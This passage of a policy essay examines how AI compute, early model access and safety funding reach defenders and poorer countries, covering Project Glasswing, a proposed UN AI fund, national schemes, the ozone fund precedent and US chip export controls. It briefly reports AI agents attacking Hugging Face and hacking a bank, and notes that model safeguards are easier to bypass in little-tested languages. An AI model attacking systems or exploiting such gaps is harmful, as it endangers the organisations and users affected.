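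There are good reasons to keep much of the rest inside the company. Its own safety team knows the newest model well and can study it before release, often with access that the company would not risk giving to others. But outsiders are more likely to publish an embarrassing result, may try ideas that the company has dismissed, and lose nothing if their findings delay a product. It would be sensible to give outsiders chips for work that benefits from independence, such as repeating a company's safety tests, and to keep chips inside for work that requires the most sensitive information.

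Cloud companies could also provide computing power, because some of their chips are idle when demand is low. Many safety experiments can pause for a few hours, so researchers could use these spare chips at little cost to the owner.

### Project Glasswing

Extra chips don't help a researcher who needs a model that its developer has not released. Britain's AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models, and Carrillo reports that it will test new ones from developers such as OpenAI. Most university researchers have to wait for the release. Waiting can be dangerous for people who defend software, because attackers may get a similar model on the same day they do.

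Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, which it announced in April 2026 together with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a leaked Anthropic blog post had warned of upcoming models that could exploit security flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws.

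Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and pledged to donate $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

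Most of the named partners are among the richest companies in the world, and all eleven are based in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own a large part of the world's AI compute. They seem odd choices for a programme to help less-resourced actors, but the justification is that billions of people use the partners' products. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lagos that installs the update is safer, even though it never had access to Mythos Preview. Participants can also look for flaws in open-source programs that many poorer organisations depend on.

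This indirect protection doesn't cover a hospital's own booking system, which a local contractor may have written fifteen years ago, or a machine whose maker no longer supplies updates. It also doesn't help anyone who doesn't install the repairs. Organisations with few technical staff are the most likely to have these problems, so the hospital may still need direct help.

By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). With roughly 50 organisations taking part, that is about 200 each in two months. If repairing each flaw took an engineer one day on average, 10,000 repairs would take about 40 years of work at 250 days a year. Apple can assign more engineers, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program at weekends may receive only a longer list of flaws to fix.

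The donations were meant for this part of the open-source world, but Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in cash. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an unofficial summary of the scheme, reports that the $4 million in cash consisted of $2.5 million for two security projects connected with the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The full $4 million would pay perhaps 20 experienced engineers for a year, at $200,000 each. Cash has become more important as AI makes flaws easier to find, because even when a model drafts a repair, people still have to decide how urgent it is and make sure that it doesn't break anything.

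On 2 June Anthropic began extending the scheme to about 150 more organisations, which each had to meet its requirements before getting access. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that the new partners came from more countries and that Anthropic expected to offer models of the same class to all its customers within weeks. If the $100 million ceiling stayed the same, the average available to each participant would have fallen from about $2 million to $500,000.

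### The case for a short list

Each new member of the scheme gives criminals another possible way to access the model. Suppose every organisation has a 0.1 percent chance each month of letting a criminal in, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one failure in a given month is then about 5 percent with 50 organisations and about 18 percent with 200. The true monthly chance could be much lower for a bank and higher for a small charity, which is one reason to set security requirements.

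The first members also tend to do the most good, because a dozen organisations that make operating systems, browsers and network equipment can protect far more people than the next dozen. A developer that has to limit membership should therefore start with them. A short list also gives the developer time to learn how people use the model and to watch for misuse.

These arguments support expanding access gradually more than keeping the list of organisations with access permanently short. Anthropic keeps the model on computers it controls or has approved, so it can suspend a careless organisation's access without recovering a copy. It could also give weaker organisations the benefits without direct access. For example, an approved security company could use the model to search a hospital's software for flaws, then give the hospital a list of them and provide an engineer to help repair them.

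OpenAI opened a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individual security workers could apply by proving their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work. Identity checks let in skilled volunteers no company would have thought to invite, but they are better at establishing who people are than what they intend to do.

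Access to Anthropic's later models may have come to depend on an organisation's country. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, describes a successor, Mythos 5.1, as open only to organisations in the United States as of September 2026. Those organisations could apply through their Anthropic, Amazon or Google account managers, and vetted network defenders had a separate route. If this is right, a hospital in Britain or Kenya would have been excluded however good its security was. The guide is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic had expanded the original scheme to more countries only three months earlier.

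Some of the opposition to restricted access came from two of Glasswing's first members, Nvidia and CrowdStrike. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and distribute security tools for AI. Its partners include CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. According to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026), the group favours models with openly available weights, both to prevent a concentration of power and to strengthen collective defence.

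Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since people who run open models need chips, but the argument still has merit for defenders whom Anthropic has not admitted. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if a foreign company or government changes its policy, and it doesn't have to send its private code to anyone. But attackers can download the same model, so open models are a good way to spread abilities that attackers already have and a poor way to give defenders a head start.

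### How long a head start should last

Project Glasswing had a spending limit but, like Nvidia's pledge, no criterion for when recipients had received enough. According to the unofficial summary, the price after the preview is $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At about ten tokens a line, five million lines of code would cost $1,250 to read once. A serious search might read the code a hundred times and write a tenth as much as it reads, which would cost about $187,500. JPMorganChase could easily afford that, but many hospitals could not, and they would lose the help when their credits ran out.

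A better end point would depend on how long defenders need. An organisation that takes one month to search its systems, two to write the repairs and three to install them everywhere needs a six-month head start. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models. If an open equivalent of Mythos Preview came the same length of time after its launch, attackers would have had it between August and November 2026. An organisation that began in April would have finished in October, perhaps just in time, but one that joined in June would have finished in December, too late even on the longer estimate.

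Admitting slower organisations last is a mistake if they have to do their own repairs, because they need the most time. A developer could begin with the makers of widely used software, as Anthropic did, and in the same week pay security companies to start looking for the worst flaws in the systems of hospitals and water utilities. The utilities would not have to pass a security review first.

Even a well-timed head start protects defenders only until a stronger model arrives. A developer could adopt a standing rule that whenever it builds a model much better at finding flaws, defenders get access a fixed number of months before the public. This would not be a promise to help forever, because the duty would end for each model and return only if the developer built a more dangerous one. The developer would also have a reason beyond generosity to help, since its own release would contribute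 to the risk defenders face.

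## Public funds and shared compute for poorer countries

Most of the chips, credits and grants that companies and governments have promised to outside researchers and defenders go to organisations in rich countries. Since 2024 the United Nations has been discussing a fund for the countries with the least AI capacity, and African, Indian and Chinese institutions have started their own schemes. All of these aim mainly to help people use or build AI, and their backers have set aside very little for making it safe.

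### The proposed global AI fund

In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states did not create one. They instead asked Guterres to suggest ways to fund AI capacity through voluntary contributions, according to *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks their 2024 agreement on digital technology.

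The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the proposed fund would do. It sorts countries into five tiers, from 0 to 4. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some basic computing equipment in their universities or ministries, a small group of specialists and a few trial projects in fields such as health. Tier 4 countries train their own large models.

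The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1. It would pay for what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity. This includes enough skills, computing power, data and access to existing models for a country to start experimenting, as well as a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. He estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could bring a group of countries to this level in two to four years.

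He did not say how many countries would be in the group. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. If all 92 shared the money equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. A country that spent a quarter of the lower sum on renting chips at $3 an hour could keep about 100 of them running for a year. That many chips would be useful to a university but too few to train a frontier model.

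Unlike most of the schemes for researchers, this fund has a proposed cut-off point. Guterres suggested that it could be temporary, with benchmarks and a plan for closing once countries had met them. The target is absolute, but the tiers are descriptions that don't specify how many specialists or chips are enough, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a country still qualified.

The plan also underestimates what a country will need after it reaches the target. Guterres notes that AI skills need constant updating, which "will require ongoing investment". A country could reach tier 1 in 2029 and slip back by 2032 because its engineers had emigrated and it couldn't afford to replace its chips. He hopes development banks and private investors will take over the funding as countries advance. Some countries will probably find this funding, but the fund would need a rule for those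 that don't.

### Two years without a pledge

Guterres also proposed several ways to raise the money. In one, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, $2 trillion of transactions would raise $1 billion. Guterres modeled this on a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But governments impose that charge by law, whereas a platform could stop donating whenever its profits fell.

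In another proposal, donors would sign binding pledges covering many years, and the fund would sell bonds against them so that it could spend the money at once. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years of using such bonds. Guterres thinks these bonds would suit data centres. They might suit the buildings and power lines, but they are a poor way to buy chips. Chips get cheaper so quickly that a fund that borrowed to buy them early would get fewer than if it had waited, and would still be repaying the loan long after they were obsolete.

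In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for the Global AI Fund, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN India. The biggest American technology companies will spend that much on computing clusters in less than two days this year. In July, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). Also in July, the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, called for a move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes".

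The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when Guterres and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) mentions no money for it, and no government or company appears to have pledged any. The summit's closing statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

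Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities. The United States is another obstacle. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was objecting to international control rather than to the fund, but a government with that view is unlikely to be the fund's first donor, since UN agencies sit on its steering committee.

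Guterres's report does not reserve any of the $1 billion to $3 billion for safety. Some of the capacity it describes would still help with safety, since a country with trained officials can write better rules for companies. But a government could reach tier 1 without testing whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### Three schemes under way

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. They aim to direct $1 billion a year for ten years towards AI projects in Africa, beginning with five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they will look for ways AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for investors, and bring governments and investors together to fund them. Example projects include farming advice by voice in local languages and software that helps clinic staff make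 decisions.

UNDP (2026) describes "orchestrating" the $10 billion from capital that already exists among governments, development banks and private investors, so the money is not a grant. Some of it may be money that they would have spent in Africa anyway, and some will be loans. If twenty countries shared $1 billion a year equally, each would get $50 million, but investors will probably prefer countries where they expect a profit, and those are unlikely to be in tier 0.

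UNDP also says the initiative can contribute to 25 million jobs. If the initiative created all of them, each would cost $400, so most would have to come from other investment. In October 2026, eight months after the launch, the two institutions said they were moving "from launch to delivery", but so far they have published targets and no results. They name no sum for safety. A clinic's software needs testing before nurses rely on it, and a lender could make such testing a condition of finance.

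In March 2024 the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, about 44 percent of it for computing power. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the cost for start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies whose projects it approves. The government has advertised an average price of about 65 rupees, or 75 cents, per chip-hour. At that price, a start-up would pay around $54,000 to rent 100 chips for a month.

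The government aims to provide more than 38,000 chips in this way, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). If each chip is about as fast as an H100, that is a quarter of a percent of the world's AI compute as Epoch AI measured it in early 2026. But Indian developers have already used some of the chips to train models. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, got access to 4,096 H100s and presented two large language models in February 2026. This shows that the scheme delivers chips to at least one well-connected company, but it is much weaker evidence that a student in a small town can get any.

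The mission's original budget allocated 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million), roughly 0.2% of the total, to "safe and trusted AI". Some projects under other headings may also improve safety, but the gap between safety spending and the rest of the budget is too large for them to narrow it much.

India is paying for its own researchers, so the scheme involves no transfer from richer countries. It could become a way for India to support other countries. Officials have proposed a platform called Maitri through which countries in the Global South would share access to AI resources.

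China has a more explicit offer for other countries. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier, began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes China's wider package for developing countries as a mixture of training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global AI governance. The organisation's main achievement so far is its list of signatories, and China does not appear to have said how much money the organisation will have or what a member must do to get help.

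| | AI 10 Billion Initiative | India's public compute | World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | Governments, development banks and private investors | The Indian government, through cloud companies | China and perhaps other members |
| What they give | Finance and help preparing projects | Chip time at a reduced price | Training and infrastructure, if it follows China's wider offer |
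| To whom | Five African countries, then twenty | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Probably its signatories |
| On what condition | A project that investors will finance | An approved project | Unclear |
| Sum | A target of $1 billion a year | About $550 million for compute | Unclear |
| Delivered so far | A launch and early planning | Chip time, and some models trained with it | An organisation with 29 signatories |
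| For safety | No stated share | About 0.2 percent of the whole mission | No stated share |
| Until when | Ten years | The end of a five-year budget | Unclear |

Announced totals are a bad guide to which of these will help most. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, twenty times what Guterres is asking for. According to his report, several recent announcements did not identify where the money would come from, and even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

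### Several routes, and weaker safeguards

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on AI capacity the day before the Bridgetown summit. The panel argues that a country doesn't need its own frontier model because it can use existing systems, adapt an open-weight model or build a small one for a particular task. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Good data can serve many projects but receives the least investment.

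This lends some support to the fund's low target, since a country with a few good datasets and rented chips may be able to do most of what it wants. It also suggests that poorer countries should spend more on datasets than on computing power. India's mission planned to do the opposite, spending more than twenty times as much on computing power as on its platform for datasets.

Access alone may not help much. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports, citing the UN panel's brief, that about two billion people were still offline in 2026. Between April and June, 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South. The panel adds that higher use doesn't guarantee better results. Countries also need people and institutions able to judge whether a system works.

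The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that their safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. For instance, a model might refuse to answer a question in English about how to make a poison, but answer the same question in a language its developer hardly tested. Cheaper access would then give speakers of that language a less safe product than English speakers get.

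The panel recommends that countries build sets of test questions with native speakers. These are among the few safety resources that a poorer country may be better placed than OpenAI to produce. A developer in San Francisco can buy a translation, but may not know which questions a mother in rural Malawi would ask about a feverish child or how she would phrase them. Every developer can then use the questions, although each would have to avoid training its models on the answers.

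The panel also suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by using narrower systems. This is true of the risks in their own systems; for example, a program that only identifies diseased cassava leaves can't give dangerous medical advice. But choosing narrower systems doesn't protect a country's banks from criminals who use a frontier model, and Guterres warned in Bridgetown that countries' ability to manage AI risks is still deeply unequal.

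### Adoption or ownership

Some economists think that poorer countries should not try to own much AI infrastructure. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, written for the Center for Global Development, points out that many of these countries' governments are already heavily in debt. Data centre subsidies and other industrial policies for AI can be expensive, and governments often measure their full cost badly. He recommends that governments improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI. Like Rawls, he gives institutions more weight than resources.

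The price of computing power is falling, so chips that a government buys lose value. The government also has to keep them in use. If a small country's researchers use them only a fifth of the time, each useful hour costs five times as much as it would at full use. Renting avoids both problems and leaves money for nurses or teachers.

The main objection is that countries relying on foreign providers can lose access. The South Centre (2025) warns that African countries could end up without digital industries of their own and dependent on foreign platforms, tools and models. In 2026 the US government restricted access to some advanced American models and later lifted the restrictions, and the episode led to calls in India for faster work on domestic AI. A hospital that relied on one of those models would have needed a replacement immediately.

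Dependence also affects safety. A country that uses a foreign model through a foreign cloud has little control over the model's safeguards, and the developer may change the model without asking. At the Bridgetown summit, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. She agreed, and said a buyer's power to stop using a product should be a condition of the sale. But a country can realistically stop using a model only if it has something to use instead.

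A government that owned its chips would still depend on foreign suppliers for spare parts, software and the next generation of chips, and export rules could cut those off too. Open-weight models would reduce a country's dependence on developers, but two coalitions of civil society groups cited by the Third World Network point out that even these models often run on infrastructure that a few companies control. The coalitions want a global public compute facility, with a network of research centres open to researchers from developing countries.

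Grigorian's argument is stronger against a small country building its own large data centre than against one keeping a modest reserve. A government could rent most of its computing power, keep copies of a few open models, and own or share enough chips to run essential services if a supplier cut it off. The regional pools that participants proposed in Bridgetown would make this cheaper, because ten countries can keep shared chips in use more easily than one country can. They would have to agree in advance who gets the chips in an emergency, when all ten may want them at once.

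As countries adopt more AI, they also have more to test. Brad Smith, vice chair of Microsoft, which sells AI services, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Even in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, only 39 percent of countries require a risk assessment before a public body starts using AI. A poor country that follows Grigorian's advice should spend some of the savings on checking the AI it adopts.

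### What the ozone fund pays for

None of these schemes defines a cost that donors owe, but an older environmental fund, the Multilateral Fund, does. It supports the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators. Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and objected to paying for the remedy. China and India stayed out of the protocol until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the fund.

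Under Article 10 of the protocol, the fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty. Incremental costs are those a country has only because of the treaty. Governments have agreed on a list of the kinds of cost that count, including converting factories, retraining workers and paying for patents, and a committee approves the amounts. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee, so neither group can outvote the other.

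Suppose a refrigerator factory must replace machinery that uses CFCs. The new machines cost $900,000, but the owner would have spent $200,000 on repairs and replacements anyway. The new coolant also adds $50,000 a year to the factory's costs, and the committee agrees to cover this for two years. The incremental cost is therefore $900,000 − $200,000 + $100,000, or $800,000. If a company from a rich country owns a quarter of the factory, the fund leaves out that share and pays $600,000.

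The committee also limits grants according to how much CFC use they end. In 1995 it set the limit for domestic refrigerator factories at $13.76 per kilogram of yearly use. If this factory used 50,000 kilograms a year, its grant would come to $12 a kilogram and would qualify. The committee refused to pay to convert any factory built after July 1995, because owners could otherwise have installed CFC machinery in the hope of a grant to remove it.

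To be eligible, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals. This threshold is absolute and does not depend directly on income, so China still qualifies, although it is now far richer than in 1991. The list of costs that countries can claim is therefore the main limit on the donors' duty. A country may remain eligible for decades, but it can claim nothing more for CFCs once its last CFC factory has converted.

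Donors refill the fund every three years. Technical experts estimate what countries will need to meet their next deadlines. Governments then negotiate a total and divide it roughly according to the scale they use for UN dues. The first round, for 1991 to 1993, was $240 million, and the round for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million. The total grew because governments added more chemicals to the treaty, including, in 2016, gases that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Donors have a limited duty to pay for each chemical, and a new duty begins when governments add another.

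By 2010 developing countries had ended nearly all production and use of CFCs, and the world has now phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The fund was only one reason for this progress. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Payment did not guarantee compliance either. After 2012, scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. But without the money, so many poor countries probably would not have met their deadlines.

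### Whether AI safety has a cost that donors could list

AI has no equivalent treaty, and so no cost of complying with one, but this may change. In Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and support so that every country can put the measures into practice. If governments agreed on such a framework, the support could cover the incremental costs of complying, and a poor country's claim would depend on what the rules required of it.

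Some of these costs would be easy to list. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules require a country to test the AI systems its public services use in each of its eight main languages. Writing the test questions with native speakers costs $150,000 per language, or $1.2 million in total. Five testers together cost $200,000 a year and rented chips cost $60,000, so the first year costs $1.46 million. In each later year the country renews a quarter of the questions, so the cost falls to $560,000. Over three years, the country would need about $2.6 million, and all 92 vulnerable countries together about $240 million.

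That is between 8 and 24 percent of what Guterres proposed for general AI capacity. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, but a few rich governments or companies could pay for a fund for this one purpose on their own. The fund could also build on existing groups. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes the launch of a network for researchers working on evaluation methods and other safety problems specific to developing countries.

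The ozone fund can subtract what a factory would have spent anyway, but it is hard to do the same for costs such as a hospital's computer security. A hospital with an old booking system should have replaced it years ago, whether or not criminals had AI. If donors pay for the whole replacement, they are paying for ordinary maintenance. If they pay only for the part that AI made necessary, someone has to estimate that part, and the estimate will change whenever attackers get a better model.

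Results are also harder to measure. A kilogram of CFCs is the same in Ghana as in Peru, so the committee could compare projects by cost per kilogram. Nobody has a similar unit for AI safety. A fund could count the languages a country tested, or the serious faults its testers found and developers fixed. Both counts are useful, but a country could raise the first by writing easy questions, and the second depends on how faulty the models were to begin with.

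AI testing also needs support for longer than factory conversion, which is done once, because a test of this year's chatbot reveals little about next year's. The closest precedent is a smaller part of the ozone fund's work, which has for decades helped pay for government offices that monitor ozone-depleting chemicals in each country. An AI fund would probably have to provide more of this continuing support and regularly review whether each country could now afford its own testers.

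It is harder to explain why donors would pay. Rich countries contributed to the ozone fund partly out of self-interest, because CFCs from a factory in India thin the ozone layer over Europe. A country with hardly any AI is not causing a comparable harm that donors could pay it to stop. But it does have people who can find where a model's safeguards fail in their own language, and developers lack such people. An American developer has a selfish reason to pay for this testing, because a fault in one language could let criminals anywhere get dangerous instructions.

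Developers could also pay directly, as a condition of selling their models. This would be fairer than asking taxpayers to fund checks on a company's product, and Mottley thinks that a developer whose agent hacked a bank in Barbados should pay for the damage. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer that had to spend $150,000 on a test might decide not to sell there, leaving the country without access. Caribbean governments could avoid this by setting one requirement together and accepting one another's tests. A fund would then need to pay only for tests in languages whose speakers are too few or too poor to give any developer a reason to do the testing.

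## Chip exports on conditions, and the nuclear bargain behind them

A poor country that can afford chips still needs a seller who is allowed to supply them. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on American designs or tools, so the US government can restrict sales even between two foreign companies. In January 2025 it published a plan that would have limited how much computing power most countries could buy.

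### The Diffusion Framework

The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the last days of the Biden administration. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three groups of countries under the framework: a few close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under US arms embargoes that already could not buy the chips, and a large group in between.

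BIS (2025) listed 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Exports to the embargoed countries faced a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would normally refuse a licence. This group includes China and Russia, but also some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan.

BIS gave each country in between an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP depends on how many calculations it does per second and the length of the numbers it uses. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country could have had roughly 50,000 of them. BIS would normally approve exports up to that total and refuse any beyond it. It could increase the allocation by up to 100% for a country whose government gave the United States certain assurances.

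Some buyers could avoid the cap. A single organisation could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, which is more than most universities could use. Companies that met strict security requirements could get allocations that did not count against their host country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

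Security was the main reason for the plan. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also predicted that such models would improve access to health care, education and food if approved organisations ran them securely. The plan therefore offered chips to buyers willing to accept safety and security measures, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

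### A ceiling without a floor

A cut-off point limits how much a donor must give, but the recipient can still buy more chips with its own money after the donor has given that much. The Framework's cap limited how many chips a country could have, so a country that had used up its allocation could not buy more at any price. The Framework also gave countries with no chips no claim to any.

The allocation was also the same for every country in the middle group, whatever its size. Barbados could have had one H100 for every six people, and India one for every 29,000. A uniform allocation is a poor measure of what a country needs, and not a much better measure of how dangerous its chips might be.

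The poorest countries would never have reached the cap. At an illustrative $25,000 per chip, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion, while an equal share of the UN's proposed AI fund might be $11 million. The cap mattered to countries with money and large ambitions, such as India, whose public scheme aims to provide 38,000 chips. Those would use about three-quarters of the allocation if they all arrived after 2024 and were as fast as an H100.

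For those countries, a fixed cap becomes tighter every year. In early 2026, 50,000 H100s were about 0.33 percent of the world's AI compute. If world compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, the same chips will then be 0.1 percent of it. Help can reasonably stop at an absolute target because the recipient can continue by itself, but an absolute cap that lasts for long ensures that the recipient falls behind. BIS planned to review the allocations every year but did not say how large the later ones would be.

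### From caps to licences

The Framework never took full effect. In May 2025, shortly before most of its requirements were to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and allied governments.

The new administration wanted to export more, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). Some advisers still wanted limits, and that month CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute.

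In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States. If American customers take a million of the chips, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau. If a company designs a chip only for China and sells none in the United States, the limit is zero.

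BIS formally withdrew most of the Framework on 19 November 2026 and the same day brought in new licence requirements, aimed mainly at remote access. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the existing controls.

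| American rule | Whom it limits | Limit | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework (January 2025, not enforced) | Most countries | Computing power of about 50,000 H100s each | Government assurances, or separate approval for a company |
| China rule (January 2026) | Buyers in China and Macau | Half of American shipments of the same chip | More sales of that chip in the United States |
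| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Data centres serving companies from Macau and embargoed countries | Computing power of about 760 H100s | A licence |

Some poor countries are still subject to rules aimed at China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company from an embargoed country needs a licence wherever it operates. A Somali company's office in Nairobi therefore faces the same requirement as a Chinese company's office there. The remote-access limit should affect the Somali company less, since few Somali companies will want to rent 760 H100s.

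BIS also began to require licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. Morrison Foerster notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must report the shipment. An American cloud company in Jakarta can therefore get chips more easily than an Indonesian one. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also makes it harder for Indonesia to build its own cloud industry.

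### Whether export controls wrong the excluded

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* draws on three accounts of justice between countries to argue that such restrictions can be unjust as well as inconvenient. It calls them chokepoints because the United States controls a stage of production that everyone else depends on.

One argument comes from the philosopher Aaron James, who holds that trade should bring fair gains to everyone who takes part. His example is strict patent rules, which may be fair among rich countries but deprive poorer ones of a fair chance to gain. Export controls may similarly add to the disadvantages that developing countries already have. This is a good argument on behalf of Indonesia or Brazil, but a weaker one for a country that could not afford the chips even without export controls.

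Another argument draws on Laura Valentini's view that coercive economic arrangements can fail to treat people with equal respect. Refusing to sell something is not usually coercion, but BIS also applies its rules to chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. This is like a baker telling other bakers not to serve a customer because they use his oven. It restricts the customer's freedom, so it requires a better justification than a refusal to give.

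The third argument extends Beitz's view of natural resources to computing power, since countries increasingly need it to take part in the world economy. This argument is the weakest of the three because Beitz began from the fact that nobody deserves the oil under their country, whereas people designed and built the chips.

Defenders of export controls usually argue that the controls protect everyone, including people in the excluded countries, by keeping dangerous AI from hostile states and giving those in the lead time to develop AI safely. *Silicon Borders* responds that justice may be a strict requirement that governments can't simply weigh against security. This goes too far, because a person in Jakarta has a claim not to die in an attack with an AI-designed pathogen as well as a claim to fair trade, and a government sometimes has to choose between the two.

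A better response is that controls may not work. Companies have designed chips to fall just within the limits, and the restrictions encourage China to make its own. The evidence is mixed. The controls seem to have reduced China's computing power much more than its capability, since two of its open models were only months behind the leaders on cyber tasks.

The article also warns that governments can use control over technology for other purposes. It cites reports that American negotiators used Ukraine's dependence on the Starlink satellite network to pressure the country. It therefore recommends limiting controls to truly strategic technology and checking whether they achieve their stated purpose. The government could still restrict exports for security reasons, but it would have to show that a licence requirement for, say, Thailand was preventing something serious.

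### Chips for Peace

A government that controls the chips could also use that control to make a deal. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and preventing states outside the agreement from undermining either commitment.

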